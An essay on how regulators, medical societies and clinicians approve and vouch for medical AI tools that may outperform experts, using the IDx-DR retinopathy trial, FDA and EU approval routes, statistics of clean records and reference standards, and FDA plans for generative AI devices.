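# Human institutions as certifiers of AI that outperforms experts: approval, endorsement, sign-off and accountability

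## What it means to vouch for answers one did not produce

In human certification of AI, AI systems produce answers and people or institutions vouch for them. Regulators test a tool and permit its use, professional societies recommend it, journals publish findings that rely on it, and individual professionals sign off on single results. Someone also has to answer for mistakes. Regulators have long done something similar for drugs and instruments. An AI tool, though, may outperform the specialists who would once have checked its answers, and in that case the certifier can no longer simply redo the work. The central question is whether approval still protects anyone then, and how an outsider could tell.

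Suppose a woman with type 2 diabetes has no known eye disease. Diabetes can damage the small vessels of the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and the damage can become advanced before she notices anything. At her family doctor's practice in the United States, an assistant photographs both eyes and uploads the pictures to a server, where a program called IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, analyses them. The program can return only two results, which the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) reproduced word for word. One reports more than mild retinopathy and advises seeing an eye specialist. She gets the other, "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". Nobody has looked at the pictures, and her family doctor may well not feel able to judge them.

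Several institutions stand behind the results of an autonomous AI program that detects diabetic retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, long the standard grader for retinopathy trials, supplied the reference standard, the answers counted as correct. It worked from wider, stereoscopic photographs taken by its own certified photographers and from cross-sectional scans of the retina. The investigators set the pass marks in advance, after discussion with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The program had to find more than 85% of the people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of those without it (its specificity). It reached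 87.2% and 90.7%. The margin on sensitivity is thin, and the 95% confidence interval, 81.8% to 91.2%, extends below the pass mark. The author list includes people from IDx, the program's maker, so the trial's credibility depends a good deal on the outside reading centre and on the pass marks having been set in advance.

The FDA authorised the program in April 2018, partly on these results. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* limits the permission to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, to one model of camera, and to use on a physician's order. It also carries a warning that patients should not rely on the program to detect any other disease. The trial gives some reason for this warning, since six people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, got no referral.

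The American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026), a chapter of the standards that an expert committee updates every year, lists screening with FDA-approved algorithms as an appropriate strategy, provided that patients who need a full eye examination get a timely referral. The committee adds that the benefits and best use of such screening "have yet to be fully determined". The family doctor ordered the test, and the maker has accepted liability by contract, an arrangement that the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "innovative but exceptional". The program also carries malpractice insurance, according to *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education*.

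### Relying on a body one cannot check

The woman can verify almost none of this. She could not grade a retinal photograph and probably could not tell a good trial from a bad one. Is it rational for her to go home reassured?

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig considers a person B who has no evidence for a proposition p but "has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons" to believe it. B may lack the training to carry out A's inquiry, or even to follow A's reasons. Hardwig holds that B's belief is rational anyway, because in any complex culture more evidence bears on a person's beliefs than that person could examine. Somebody who insisted on independent judgement about everything would end up with crude, untested opinions.

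What B has, on this account, is an odd kind of reason, because it is not evidence for p. The case for p gets no stronger when B finds out that A has made it. Appeals to authority also have to stop somewhere, and if the chain is sound it stops with someone who holds the evidence. (One might object that an expert's word surely is evidence. Hardwig allows that this depends on what "evidence" means, and says that most of his argument needs only that B's reasons depend on A's.)

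In the eye test, the chain runs from the patient to her doctor, to the diabetes association, to the FDA, to the investigators and the reading centre. But the people at the far end have never examined her eyes, and their evidence is about the program. Hardwig's own extreme case was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment, and he suggested that perhaps only the community knows the result. Somebody held each piece of the evidence in that case, whereas the evidence about this woman's retina exists only as a computation until a specialist examines her.

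*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that the program itself cannot be Hardwig's expert A, because expertise requires understanding, which predictive accuracy does not supply. On that view, a person who has properly taken an AI system into their own practice can form a hybrid with it, which can be both expert and authority. Whether or not this is right, the patient depends on a program and the people who work with it, and those people know how often the program errs but not whether it erred in her case.

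Knowing that a source is reliable is different from knowing that a particular answer is right. In the trial, 25 of the 581 people with a negative result had the disease, about one in 23. The investigators had enriched the trial with people likelier to be ill. If one patient in ten had the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about one negative result in 65 would be wrong. So even the source's reliability depends on which patients are tested. A worthless source can also give many correct answers. A program that printed "negative" for everybody would have been right about 621 of the 819 people whose results the investigators could fully analyse, or three in four, while finding no disease.

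A patient therefore needs some way to judge the bodies that assess the source. An epistemic anchor is a body whose judgement others rely on to decide what to believe, because it is known, independent and answerable. Hardwig doubts that a layperson can choose one well. By asking the right questions she can catch only the more obvious quacks, and she can rank experts only by consulting other experts. She can still refuse to defer to someone who has an interest in the outcome, argues in bad faith or covers for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to her than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument itself.

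This gives her grounds to ask for competence, which for Hardwig means sustained and relevant inquiry, so a competent expert can sometimes be wrong. She also has grounds to ask for independence, and the diabetes association publishes the interests of each contributor to its standards for much the same reason. Hardwig does not spell out a need for a track record or something to lose, but both suit her position because she can learn that an agency withdrew a bad device, or faced consequences for a mistake, without understanding retinas.

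### Four roles that come apart

*Certification* is a body's decision that a tool is good enough for a stated use, made by testing the tool without checking each answer. The European Union has approved ChestLink to report normal chest X-rays. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* presents it as an example of an autonomous tool, meaning that its output takes effect without a professional reviewing it first. No radiologist signs these reports. The approval permits hospitals to use the program but is not a recommendation to use it, and it does not by itself settle who pays if the program reports a diseased lung as normal.

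*Endorsement* is a professional or scientific body's recommendation that practitioners use a tool or a kind of tool. A body can endorse something that has not been certified. The American Diabetes Association's recommendation on AI also supports programmes in which people read retinal photographs remotely, and it does not require FDA approval for those programmes. The association does not sign any patient's result or promise to compensate anyone.

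*Sign-off* is a named person's approval of one AI output, before or after it takes effect. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which software chooses and issues prescriptions for acne creams. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* quotes Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy as saying that taking part does not mean the state has "approved, endorsed, certified, or vouched for the product". HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. Later in the pilot, physicians will spot-check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, but every prescription will still carry a clinician's name. Most of those names may belong to clinicians who never saw the prescription, so they would not be sign-off in any useful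 sense.

*Answerability* is the duty to explain an error, remedy it and bear its consequences. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for results that no clinician has signed. It could accept the same liability by contract for a program that no regulator had reviewed and no medical society had recommended, because a promise to pay does not depend on review or recommendation.

In ordinary practice, the same person fills some of these roles, which is probably why people confuse them. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that when a radiologist confirms or rejects a program's suggestion, most legal experts still hold the radiologist responsible for the final decision. But Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups of healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA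 to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. If they succeed, a doctor could sign off on a decision for which someone else is accountable.

The number of institutions behind a result can also overstate how many independent checks it has had. The diabetes association considered published trials of the tools it names, but it recommends "FDA-approved" algorithms, so its assurance rests partly on the FDA's. An error in the FDA's decision would affect both bodies' assurances to the patient.

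### How far AI does outperform the experts

The premise that AI outperforms experts is strongest for a narrow question about a standard kind of image. Abràmoff and colleagues compared their program, which found 87.2% of cases, with earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found on average 33%, 34% or 73% by the same grading scale. Those studies had different patients, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The newest results support autonomous use more clearly than superiority. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, tested another retinopathy tool in three prospective trials with over 1,200 patients, but a panel of expert readers set the reference standard, so the trials could not show the tool outperforming them. In a skin-cancer study described in HealthDay's *EADV* (2026), 8,391 patients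 went through a pathway in which software discharged cases it classed as benign without a clinician's review. Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy, against 43% in face-to-face care, and missed cancers were rare. Fewer biopsies are a gain only if missed cancers remain rare over longer follow-up, and because the study compared whole pathways, it does not show that software beats dermatologists on the same lesions. The premise is much weaker for comprehensive eye examinations, which the American Diabetes Association says photographs cannot replace, and for open-ended clinical tools. In August 2026 the FDA was still asking how to test such tools, and Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that it was considering a process like the credentialing of physicians.

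### Two agencies

Suppose, though, that a country has one AI that classifies retinal photographs better than any of its specialists, and two agencies that receive the same monthly batches of its answers for approval. The Inspectorate re-examines a sample of the patients in each batch with slower and better methods, and approves the batch if the results meet a pass mark set beforehand. The Stamp Office approves every batch on arrival. What could an outsider observe that would tell the two agencies apart?

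While the AI is good, the approvals and the accuracy of what each agency approved are almost no use for telling the agencies apart, because the answers are the same. If each batch has a probability q of failing a real test, the Inspectorate will approve n batches in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With one bad batch in a hundred, it has a 37% chance of going 100 months without a refusal. An outsider who began at even odds would then think it about 73% likely that this honest agency is a rubber stamp. With one bad batch in a thousand, the same record would raise that probability only to 52%, so the better the AI, the less the record helps to distinguish the Inspectorate from the Stamp Office. Compensation does not help either, since the Stamp Office could pay every injured patient promptly from an insurance fund and be fully answerable without having checked anything.

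The outsider learns far more from a refusal. The Stamp Office never refuses, so an agency that refuses even one batch can't be the Stamp Office. But an agency that refused occasional batches at random would also pass this test, so the outsider would want to know that the refusals fell on the bad batches. It could take years for the AI to fail, but somebody could plant a failure by reversing some of the answers in one batch and sending it to both agencies. That person only has to remember which answers they reversed, so they don't need to be better than the AI at reading retinas.

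The agencies would also leave different records before each decision. The Inspectorate would have a dated pass mark, a list of re-examined patients and a file of results, including the months when a batch only just passed. The Stamp Office could forge such a file, and the outsider probably could not tell. Other specialists might be able to tell the difference if the Inspectorate published its data and they re-examined some of the patients. The outsider would then have to rely on those specialists, which adds another link to Hardwig's chain.

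## How regulators approve AI tools whose reasoning they cannot follow

A regulator can measure how often a program makes mistakes without following its reasoning. Before testing, the regulator and the maker agree on an intended use, a patient population, an endpoint (the quantity to be measured) and a threshold the result must reach. Investigators then run the program on patients from that population and compare its outputs with a reference standard. The test treats the program as a black box, so it would also work on a program of any other design, or on a person. The resulting permission is narrow because the test covers only specific conditions. If a clinic ran IDx-DR with a different camera, for example, the trial would not have measured how accurate its results were.

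FDA reviewers knew something about how IDx-DR works, because IDx gave them a description of its algorithms. This is recorded in the decision summary reprinted in *IDx-DR* by Innolitics, a consultancy that takes medical software through FDA review. The program has separate detectors for signs that ophthalmologists look for, such as haemorrhages and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls), and another algorithm combines their outputs. Most of the detectors, however, are neural networks trained on more than a million patches of retinal images, and nobody can tell from inspecting such a network why it responds to one patch and not another. Reviewers could see that the program looked for sensible signs, but they needed a trial to find out how well it detected them.

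### The trial behind the first autonomous approval

IDx paid for the trial, so the investigators kept the company away from the results. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began, held the images and outputs in escrow, and did the maintenance that IDx would normally have done. Three readers at the Wisconsin centre graded each participant's photographs without seeing the program's output, and the trial used the majority grade.

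The clinic staff who took the program's photographs had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. This made the trial harder to pass but more informative, because the FDA was deciding whether to approve the program for clinics with staff like these. The program found 87.2% of cases in the clinics, while an almost identical version had found 97% in a laboratory dataset. A regulator relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the program to miss about 3 cases in 100, when it missed about 13 in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to less skilled photographers, a stricter reference standard (the Wisconsin photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina), and enrolling patients before anyone knew whether their images would be suitable.

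The pass marks of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity were less demanding than they look, because the hypotheses that the trial had to reject were lower, at 75% and 77.5%. The pass marks were the alternative hypotheses in the statistical plan, the performance that the investigators expected and used to work out how many patients to enrol. The trial therefore gave strong evidence that the program finds more than 75% of cases. The evidence that it finds more than 85% is weaker, because the estimate was only two points above that mark and a true sensitivity of 82% would also fit the data.

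The comparison left out 73 of the 892 people who completed all procedures. Forty had no finished grading from the reading centre. If all 40 gradings had contradicted the program, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, above 75% but below 85%. The other 33 got no result because the program rejected their images, and ten of them had the disease. The FDA's labelling therefore includes an instruction for clinics to retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

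Most of the cases the program missed were milder. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with proliferative disease, the stage at which fragile new vessels grow. It flagged 47 of 51 when the investigators also counted people with swelling that only a cross-sectional scan could reveal.

Missing one case in eight would be unacceptable in many tests. The FDA accepted it here because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch a patient whom the program misses this year, and because some patients will see an eye specialist anyway. The first reason is weaker if the program repeats its mistakes. In a separate study, staff put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each, with different operators and cameras, and 23 of the 24 got the same output every time. A program this consistent will probably make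 the same mistake about the same eye next year unless the disease has advanced by then. The second screening is therefore far from independent of the first, though it may still catch the disease in time.

The trial used sensitivity as a surrogate outcome, a quick measure that stands in for the result that matters. It did not measure whether people who had the test kept more of their sight. The FDA's case for benefit also relied on older evidence that early detection and treatment prevent vision loss.

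### How much a clean record proves

A program that makes no mistakes in n test cases may still have a true error rate p above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 flawless cases the error rate could still be as high as 1%, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 flawless cases.

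IDx-DR caught all 16 cases of proliferative disease in the trial. The 3/n approximation, which is rough for small samples, puts the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at 19%, and the exact bound is 17%. So the trial is compatible with a program that misses one in six of these patients, who are in the most danger, although nobody has a particular reason to think that IDx-DR does.

Comparing two good tools is much harder than checking one against a threshold. Take a tool with an error rate p₁ and another with an error rate p₂, each tested on its own group of patients. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

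n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For error rates of 2% and 3%, this gives about 3,800 cases per group. For 0.2% and 0.3%, it gives about 39,000. The better tool makes a third fewer mistakes in both comparisons, but when mistakes are ten times rarer, investigators need about ten times as many cases to see enough of them.

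The 3,800 cases per group must be ones in which the mistake could occur, so if the mistake is a missed disease and one patient in ten has the disease, investigators must screen 38,000 people per group. They can screen fewer by running both tools on the same images, because then only the images that one tool gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If the better tool errs only where the worse one does too, about 800 cases are enough to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 3% one. If the two never err on the same image, about 3,900 cases are needed, and the only advantage is that the study needs one group of patients instead of two.

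This is less of a problem for the regulator, because approval only requires a tool to be good enough, than for a hospital choosing between two approved tools or a maker who wants to show that a new version beats the old one. When error rates are this low, the reference standard may also contain more mistakes than the tool makes.

### Three American routes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and makers have three main routes to market. *Premarket approval* is for class III, the riskiest devices, and requires the maker to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with evidence from clinical trials. *De Novo classification* is for new kinds of device of low or moderate risk with no comparable device on the market. The most common route, the *510(k)* (named after a section of the device law), requires the maker to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already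 on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness.

IDx-DR took the De Novo route, and the FDA's decision also created a new class II category, "retinal diagnostic software device". Makers of devices in this category must test the program's accuracy under expected conditions of use, report a confidence interval for each measure, train the operators and show that the training works. Later entrants needed only a 510(k), and the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists products from AEYE Health and Eyenuk in the category. The evidence for later entrants was not necessarily weaker, because the same requirements applied. AEYE Health, for instance, is the company behind the three prospective trials by Dvey-Aharon and colleagues.

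The FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy to the drug industry. IntuitionLabs counted 335 authorisations dated 2025, compared with 42 from 1995 to 2015. About three-quarters of the decisions in the first half of 2026 were in radiology. The total is approximate, because the FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that it is not comprehensive. Very few of these products resemble IDx-DR, since most assist a clinician who still reads the image.

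Nearly all the AI devices on the FDA's list came through the 510(k) route. A study of the 903 devices listed up to August 2024, reported by the regulatory affairs society RAPS (2025), counted 877 by that route and 22 by De Novo. In almost a quarter of the public summaries, the maker stated that it had done no clinical performance study. Another review, of 691 devices, cited by IntuitionLabs, found that 1.6% cited a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes. These figures may overstate how little testing took place, because a public summary can leave out evidence that FDA reviewers saw, but they do describe what a hospital or patient can check.

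In the same review, makers had recalled 5.8% of the devices, mostly for software faults. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 950 devices to recall records and found 60 with at least one recall. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not been tested in a clinical trial. A recall rate of about 6% is weak evidence that the devices are safe, because somebody has to notice a fault before a device can be recalled. An early recall is therefore partly good news, since it shows that somebody was checking. If a program misses slightly more tumours than it should, the fault is hard to notice because the affected patients go home with normal results.

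### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union leaves most of this work to notified bodies, which are testing organisations that national authorities designate and manufacturers pay. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The notified body examines the maker's quality system and clinical evaluation, and the maker can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the Union. ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, went through this process as a class IIb device. For most software, the notified body publishes no account of its reasoning comparable to the FDA's summary for IDx-DR, so outsiders have much less information about why a tool passed. The EU's AI Act phases in further duties for such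 products on data, logging and human oversight.

In Great Britain the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) accepts CE-marked devices and also runs a domestic route through "approved bodies", which do the same job as notified bodies. British rules still derive from older European directives, and they leave much diagnostic software in class I, where the manufacturer itself declares that its product complies. The MHRA has said it intends to move such software into higher classes. Since 2024 it has also run a trial scheme, the AI Airlock, in which it works with the makers of a few AI products on the regulatory problems those products raise.

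### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that regulators should not require AI systems to be explainable, because doctors have often used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain, and there is still no agreed explanation of how lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder. London adds that theories about mechanisms in medicine are often wrong, so a good explanation doesn't guarantee that a treatment works, and that requiring explainable models could force doctors to use less accurate ones. He wants regulators to require careful proof that a system is accurate at a particular task and to restrict its use to that task.

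This supports the approval of IDx-DR reasonably well, but it gives weaker support to the rest of the FDA's list. Drug regulators normally want randomised trials that measure effects in patients, and hardly any AI devices have been tested in one. If we trust lithium because patients in trials did better on it, that gives us no reason to trust a program that its maker compared only with experts' labels on stored images. Anyone who takes London's comparison seriously should probably want more evidence for AI tools than regulators now require.

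In one known case, looking inside a model also revealed a problem that accuracy testing had missed. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. One of the models had learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the hospital records because doctors sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat at home would have sent away some of its most vulnerable patients. The team decided against using the project's most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the same rule and nobody could check.

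London could answer that the hospital should have tested what would happen to patients if doctors followed the model's advice, rather than how accurately the model predicted deaths under existing care. A trial of that would have exposed the problem. I think this answer is correct but incomplete, because the trial would have put asthmatic patients at risk, whereas a person who could read the rule found the problem without doing so.

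The more common objection to London is that software changes and drugs do not. A maker can replace a program overnight, and even an unaltered program can fail when its inputs change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital at the University of Michigan that switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. The software had not changed, but the patients had with the Covid-19 pandemic, and the program was raising false alarms.

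Drugs can have this problem too. Bacteria evolve, so an antibiotic that reliably cured an infection in 1950 may fail today although its molecule is the same. Health services therefore test bacteria for resistance year after year, and a better theory of how the antibiotic works would not replace the testing. The objection does little to show that AI must be explainable, but it is a reason not to approve a program permanently, because the evidence covers one version on one mix of patients.

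### Approving changes in advance

IDx had to give the FDA a protocol for updates, which set out how large a technical change would require a new 510(k). For version 2.3, according to Innolitics, the company tested the modified algorithm on an existing dataset. The move to a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye instead of two, was a larger change. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a study, funded by the maker, that enrolled new patients at eight primary care sites in 2023 to test this change.

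A *predetermined change control plan* goes further than such a protocol. In its original application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the procedure for making them and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that fit it without asking again. The first plans date from about 2020, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress gave explicit authority for them only some years later. According to IntuitionLabs, 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such plans. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) issued an order that placed one type of radiology software in class II and made a change control plan part of that type's definition.

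These plans let the regulator judge the maker's testing procedure once and then rely on it, which is reasonable if the procedure is sound. A procedure can go wrong in at least two ways. First, if each update may be up to two points less sensitive than the version before it, ten updates could lower sensitivity by twenty points without any of them failing, so each update has to be compared with the version the FDA authorised. Second, a maker that tests many updates may get a success by chance. Suppose it tests 20 updates, none of them better than the current version, and each test has a 2.5% chance of a false success. The chance that at least one update looks like an improvement is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the maker reported only the successful test, the regulator would not know about the other 19. A maker with a very accurate tool will rarely have the tens of thousands of cases needed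 to show that an update is a real improvement, so in practice its tests are likely to show only that the update is not much worse.

### Software that the FDA leaves to the professional

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the FDA's control. Such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as records and guidelines, and it must advise a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In effect, the law leaves it to the professional, not the FDA, to check the software. IDx-DR would not qualify, because it analyses images and nobody reviews its results.

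In January 2026 the FDA changed how it interprets these conditions. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions remains outside the exemption because clinicians in an emergency do not have time to review the recommendation.

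The condition about independent review works best when a doctor can check the software's justification without knowing how the software reached its answer. If a program recommends a drug and cites a guideline, the doctor can open the guideline and see whether it supports the drug for this patient. But if a program is right more often than the doctor because it has picked up patterns that no guideline contains, the justification it displays is not what makes it accurate, even though the doctor can still review that justification. The exemption therefore suits tools that save a competent professional time, but it fits poorly with tools valued for outperforming the professional. The arrangement also includes no test of whether the review takes place.

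Companies have an incentive to design tools that qualify for the exemption. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that no company wanted to be the guinea pig.

### Generative AI and the idea of an examination

The FDA's method for IDx-DR depends on a small set of possible outputs. A program that can only return "refer" or "rescreen in 12 months" has a measurable sensitivity and specificity. A chatbot that discusses symptoms can receive any question and give any answer, so there is no short list of outcomes to count. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on this problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public and a comment deadline of 19 October. The FDA says the paper is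 not guidance and leaves open whether it has the legal powers to do what the paper describes.

The proposal starts from two scales of risk. The first rises from giving neutral information, to steering the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second measures how bad it would be to rely on a wrong output. The most detailed account, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, although the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an output does not lower its ranking. Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for clinicians, because patients cannot check the answers.

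The FDA suggests testing these products roughly as medicine tests its doctors. No examiner tries a medical student on every case that the student will ever meet, and a maker could not try a chatbot on every conversation either. Testing would begin with benchmarks, in ten areas that the maker would select from according to the product's use and risk. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the approved purpose when a user tries to push the software out of it, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when somebody rephrases a question. Sending every patient to hospital would count as a failure too. After the benchmarks comes "clinical confirmation", for which the FDA lists five methods in order of rigour:

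- running the software on past patients' data
- running it alongside real care while hiding its outputs from the clinicians
- having trained actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its answers on real cases
- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

A low-risk product might never need the last of these. For questions without a single right answer, the FDA is considering a comparison with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". A tool could meet the second standard and still perform worse than half of all clinicians.

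We can learn about a doctor from an examination largely because of what we already know about people. Someone who can work out a safe dose for a child with kidney disease can nearly always work out one for an adult, so examiners can test a sample and infer the rest. We have much less reason to assume this about a language model, which may answer a question correctly and then fail on a paraphrase of it. The FDA's inclusion of paraphrases among the tests suggests that it has the same worry. By the 3/n rule, a chatbot that handles 3,000 simulated emergencies without a mistake probably has an error rate below 0.1% on emergencies like those. But real patients describe their symptoms in ways that the people who wrote the simulations did not think of, and the bound does not cover those.

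Covington's lawyers point out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing three classes. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that a pass mark should come from the product's design requirements, and that the FDA has not discussed how a maker should write such requirements for software whose outputs vary. She thinks this question should have come before the discussion of risk. It seems to me the most serious gap in the FDA's paper, because approval by performance has no force unless someone sets the threshold beforehand.

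It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that it had not, but Innolitics says that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The two statements may be compatible, since Innolitics describes the product as a conversational front end on a fixed protocol, which the FDA may not count as generative AI. A federal pilot scheme called TEMPO exempts some digital health products from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice.

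The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, which may be the most consequential idea in the paper. Makers would repeat the benchmarks periodically, independent clinicians would review samples of real outputs, and somebody would watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which sells services that makers would need for this, strongly favours the idea, arguing that a trial measures one version at one moment while monitoring continues. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also welcomed the emphasis on monitoring. She told MedTech Dive that makers should be responsible for keeping their products working well, and that in her experience this does not always happen.

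The value of accepting more uncertainty at approval in exchange for monitoring after launch depends on how many outputs people review. Suppose a product had a 2% rate of serious errors at approval, and the supplier of its underlying language model released an update that raised the rate to 3%. Clinicians would need to review about 1,750 outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At 100 a month, that would take almost a year and a half, and patients would be using the worse version meanwhile. The FDA has asked how device makers could learn of such updates in advance, for example through contracts, and has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with it. Lenz notes that the FDA said years ago, in guidance on other devices, that data collected after a product's launch could make up for some uncertainty before it. In her experience, the agency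 has been reluctant to accept that exchange.

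## Who supplies the correct answers when the AI is better than the experts

Clinicians who review samples of a product's outputs can count its errors only if somebody knows the right answers, and the same is true of any trial before approval. For most medical tools, specialists supply those answers, which works while they are more accurate than the tool. Once the tool is more accurate, its correct answers are counted as errors whenever the specialists are wrong.

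Suppose a specialist correctly judges whether an X-ray shows a fracture in 90% of cases, a tool does so in 98%, and their errors are independent. An evaluator who doesn't know the truth uses the specialist's answers as the reference standard and counts how often the tool agrees. The two agree when both are right (0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882) and when both are wrong (0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002), because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The tool therefore scores 88.4%, a little below the specialist's true accuracy. Even a perfect tool would score only 90%, while a program that copied the specialist, errors included, would score 100%.

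In 1,000 cases, the tool and the specialist disagree 116 times. The tool is right in 98 of those cases and the specialist in 18, so when the tool is graded against the specialist's answers, 84% of its recorded errors are correct answers.

An evaluator who knew the specialist's accuracy, e, could correct for the specialist's errors. The measured agreement is a = et + (1 − e)(1 − t), where t is the tool's accuracy, so t = (a − 1 + e)/(2e − 1), which is 98% here. But measuring e requires knowing the correct answers, and the result is sensitive to e. An evaluator who believed that specialists were right 92% of the time would conclude that the tool's accuracy was 95.7%. The formula also assumes that the tool and the specialist make errors independently. If the tool erred only on cases that the specialist also got wrong, the measured agreement would be 92%, and a tool that learned from specialists'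 labels probably shares some of their mistakes.

### Errors in the answer key

Grading against official answers can fail even in physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six sets of problems that researchers use to test language models. In the three sets drawn from public sources, the physicists reviewed 152 cases in which the graders had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. They attributed four to mistakes by the model. In the rest, the question or its official solution was faulty, or the grading software had failed to recognise a correct answer. For example, one model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and got no credit because the answer key had the same quantity written as (√6/18)P.

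On a harder set of questions that experts had written, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. The corrected score is probably somewhat too high, because the set shrank from 202 questions to 116 and the physicists audited only questions that the model had apparently failed. They therefore had little chance to catch cases where the model's wrong answer matched a wrong answer key. Still, they could tell that a key was wrong when they were asked to check it, and people may keep that ability for some time after a model becomes better than they are at solving the problems.

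A bad standard can also make a tool look better than it is. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes people who labelled 50 medical images with and without an AI's help. Against the labels that came with the images, the AI seemed to improve their accuracy a great deal. Against new labels from an independent radiologist, they scored 80.8% with the AI and 78.4% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The same unaided answers had scored 60.4% against the original labels, 18 points lower.

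### Five tools at one hospital

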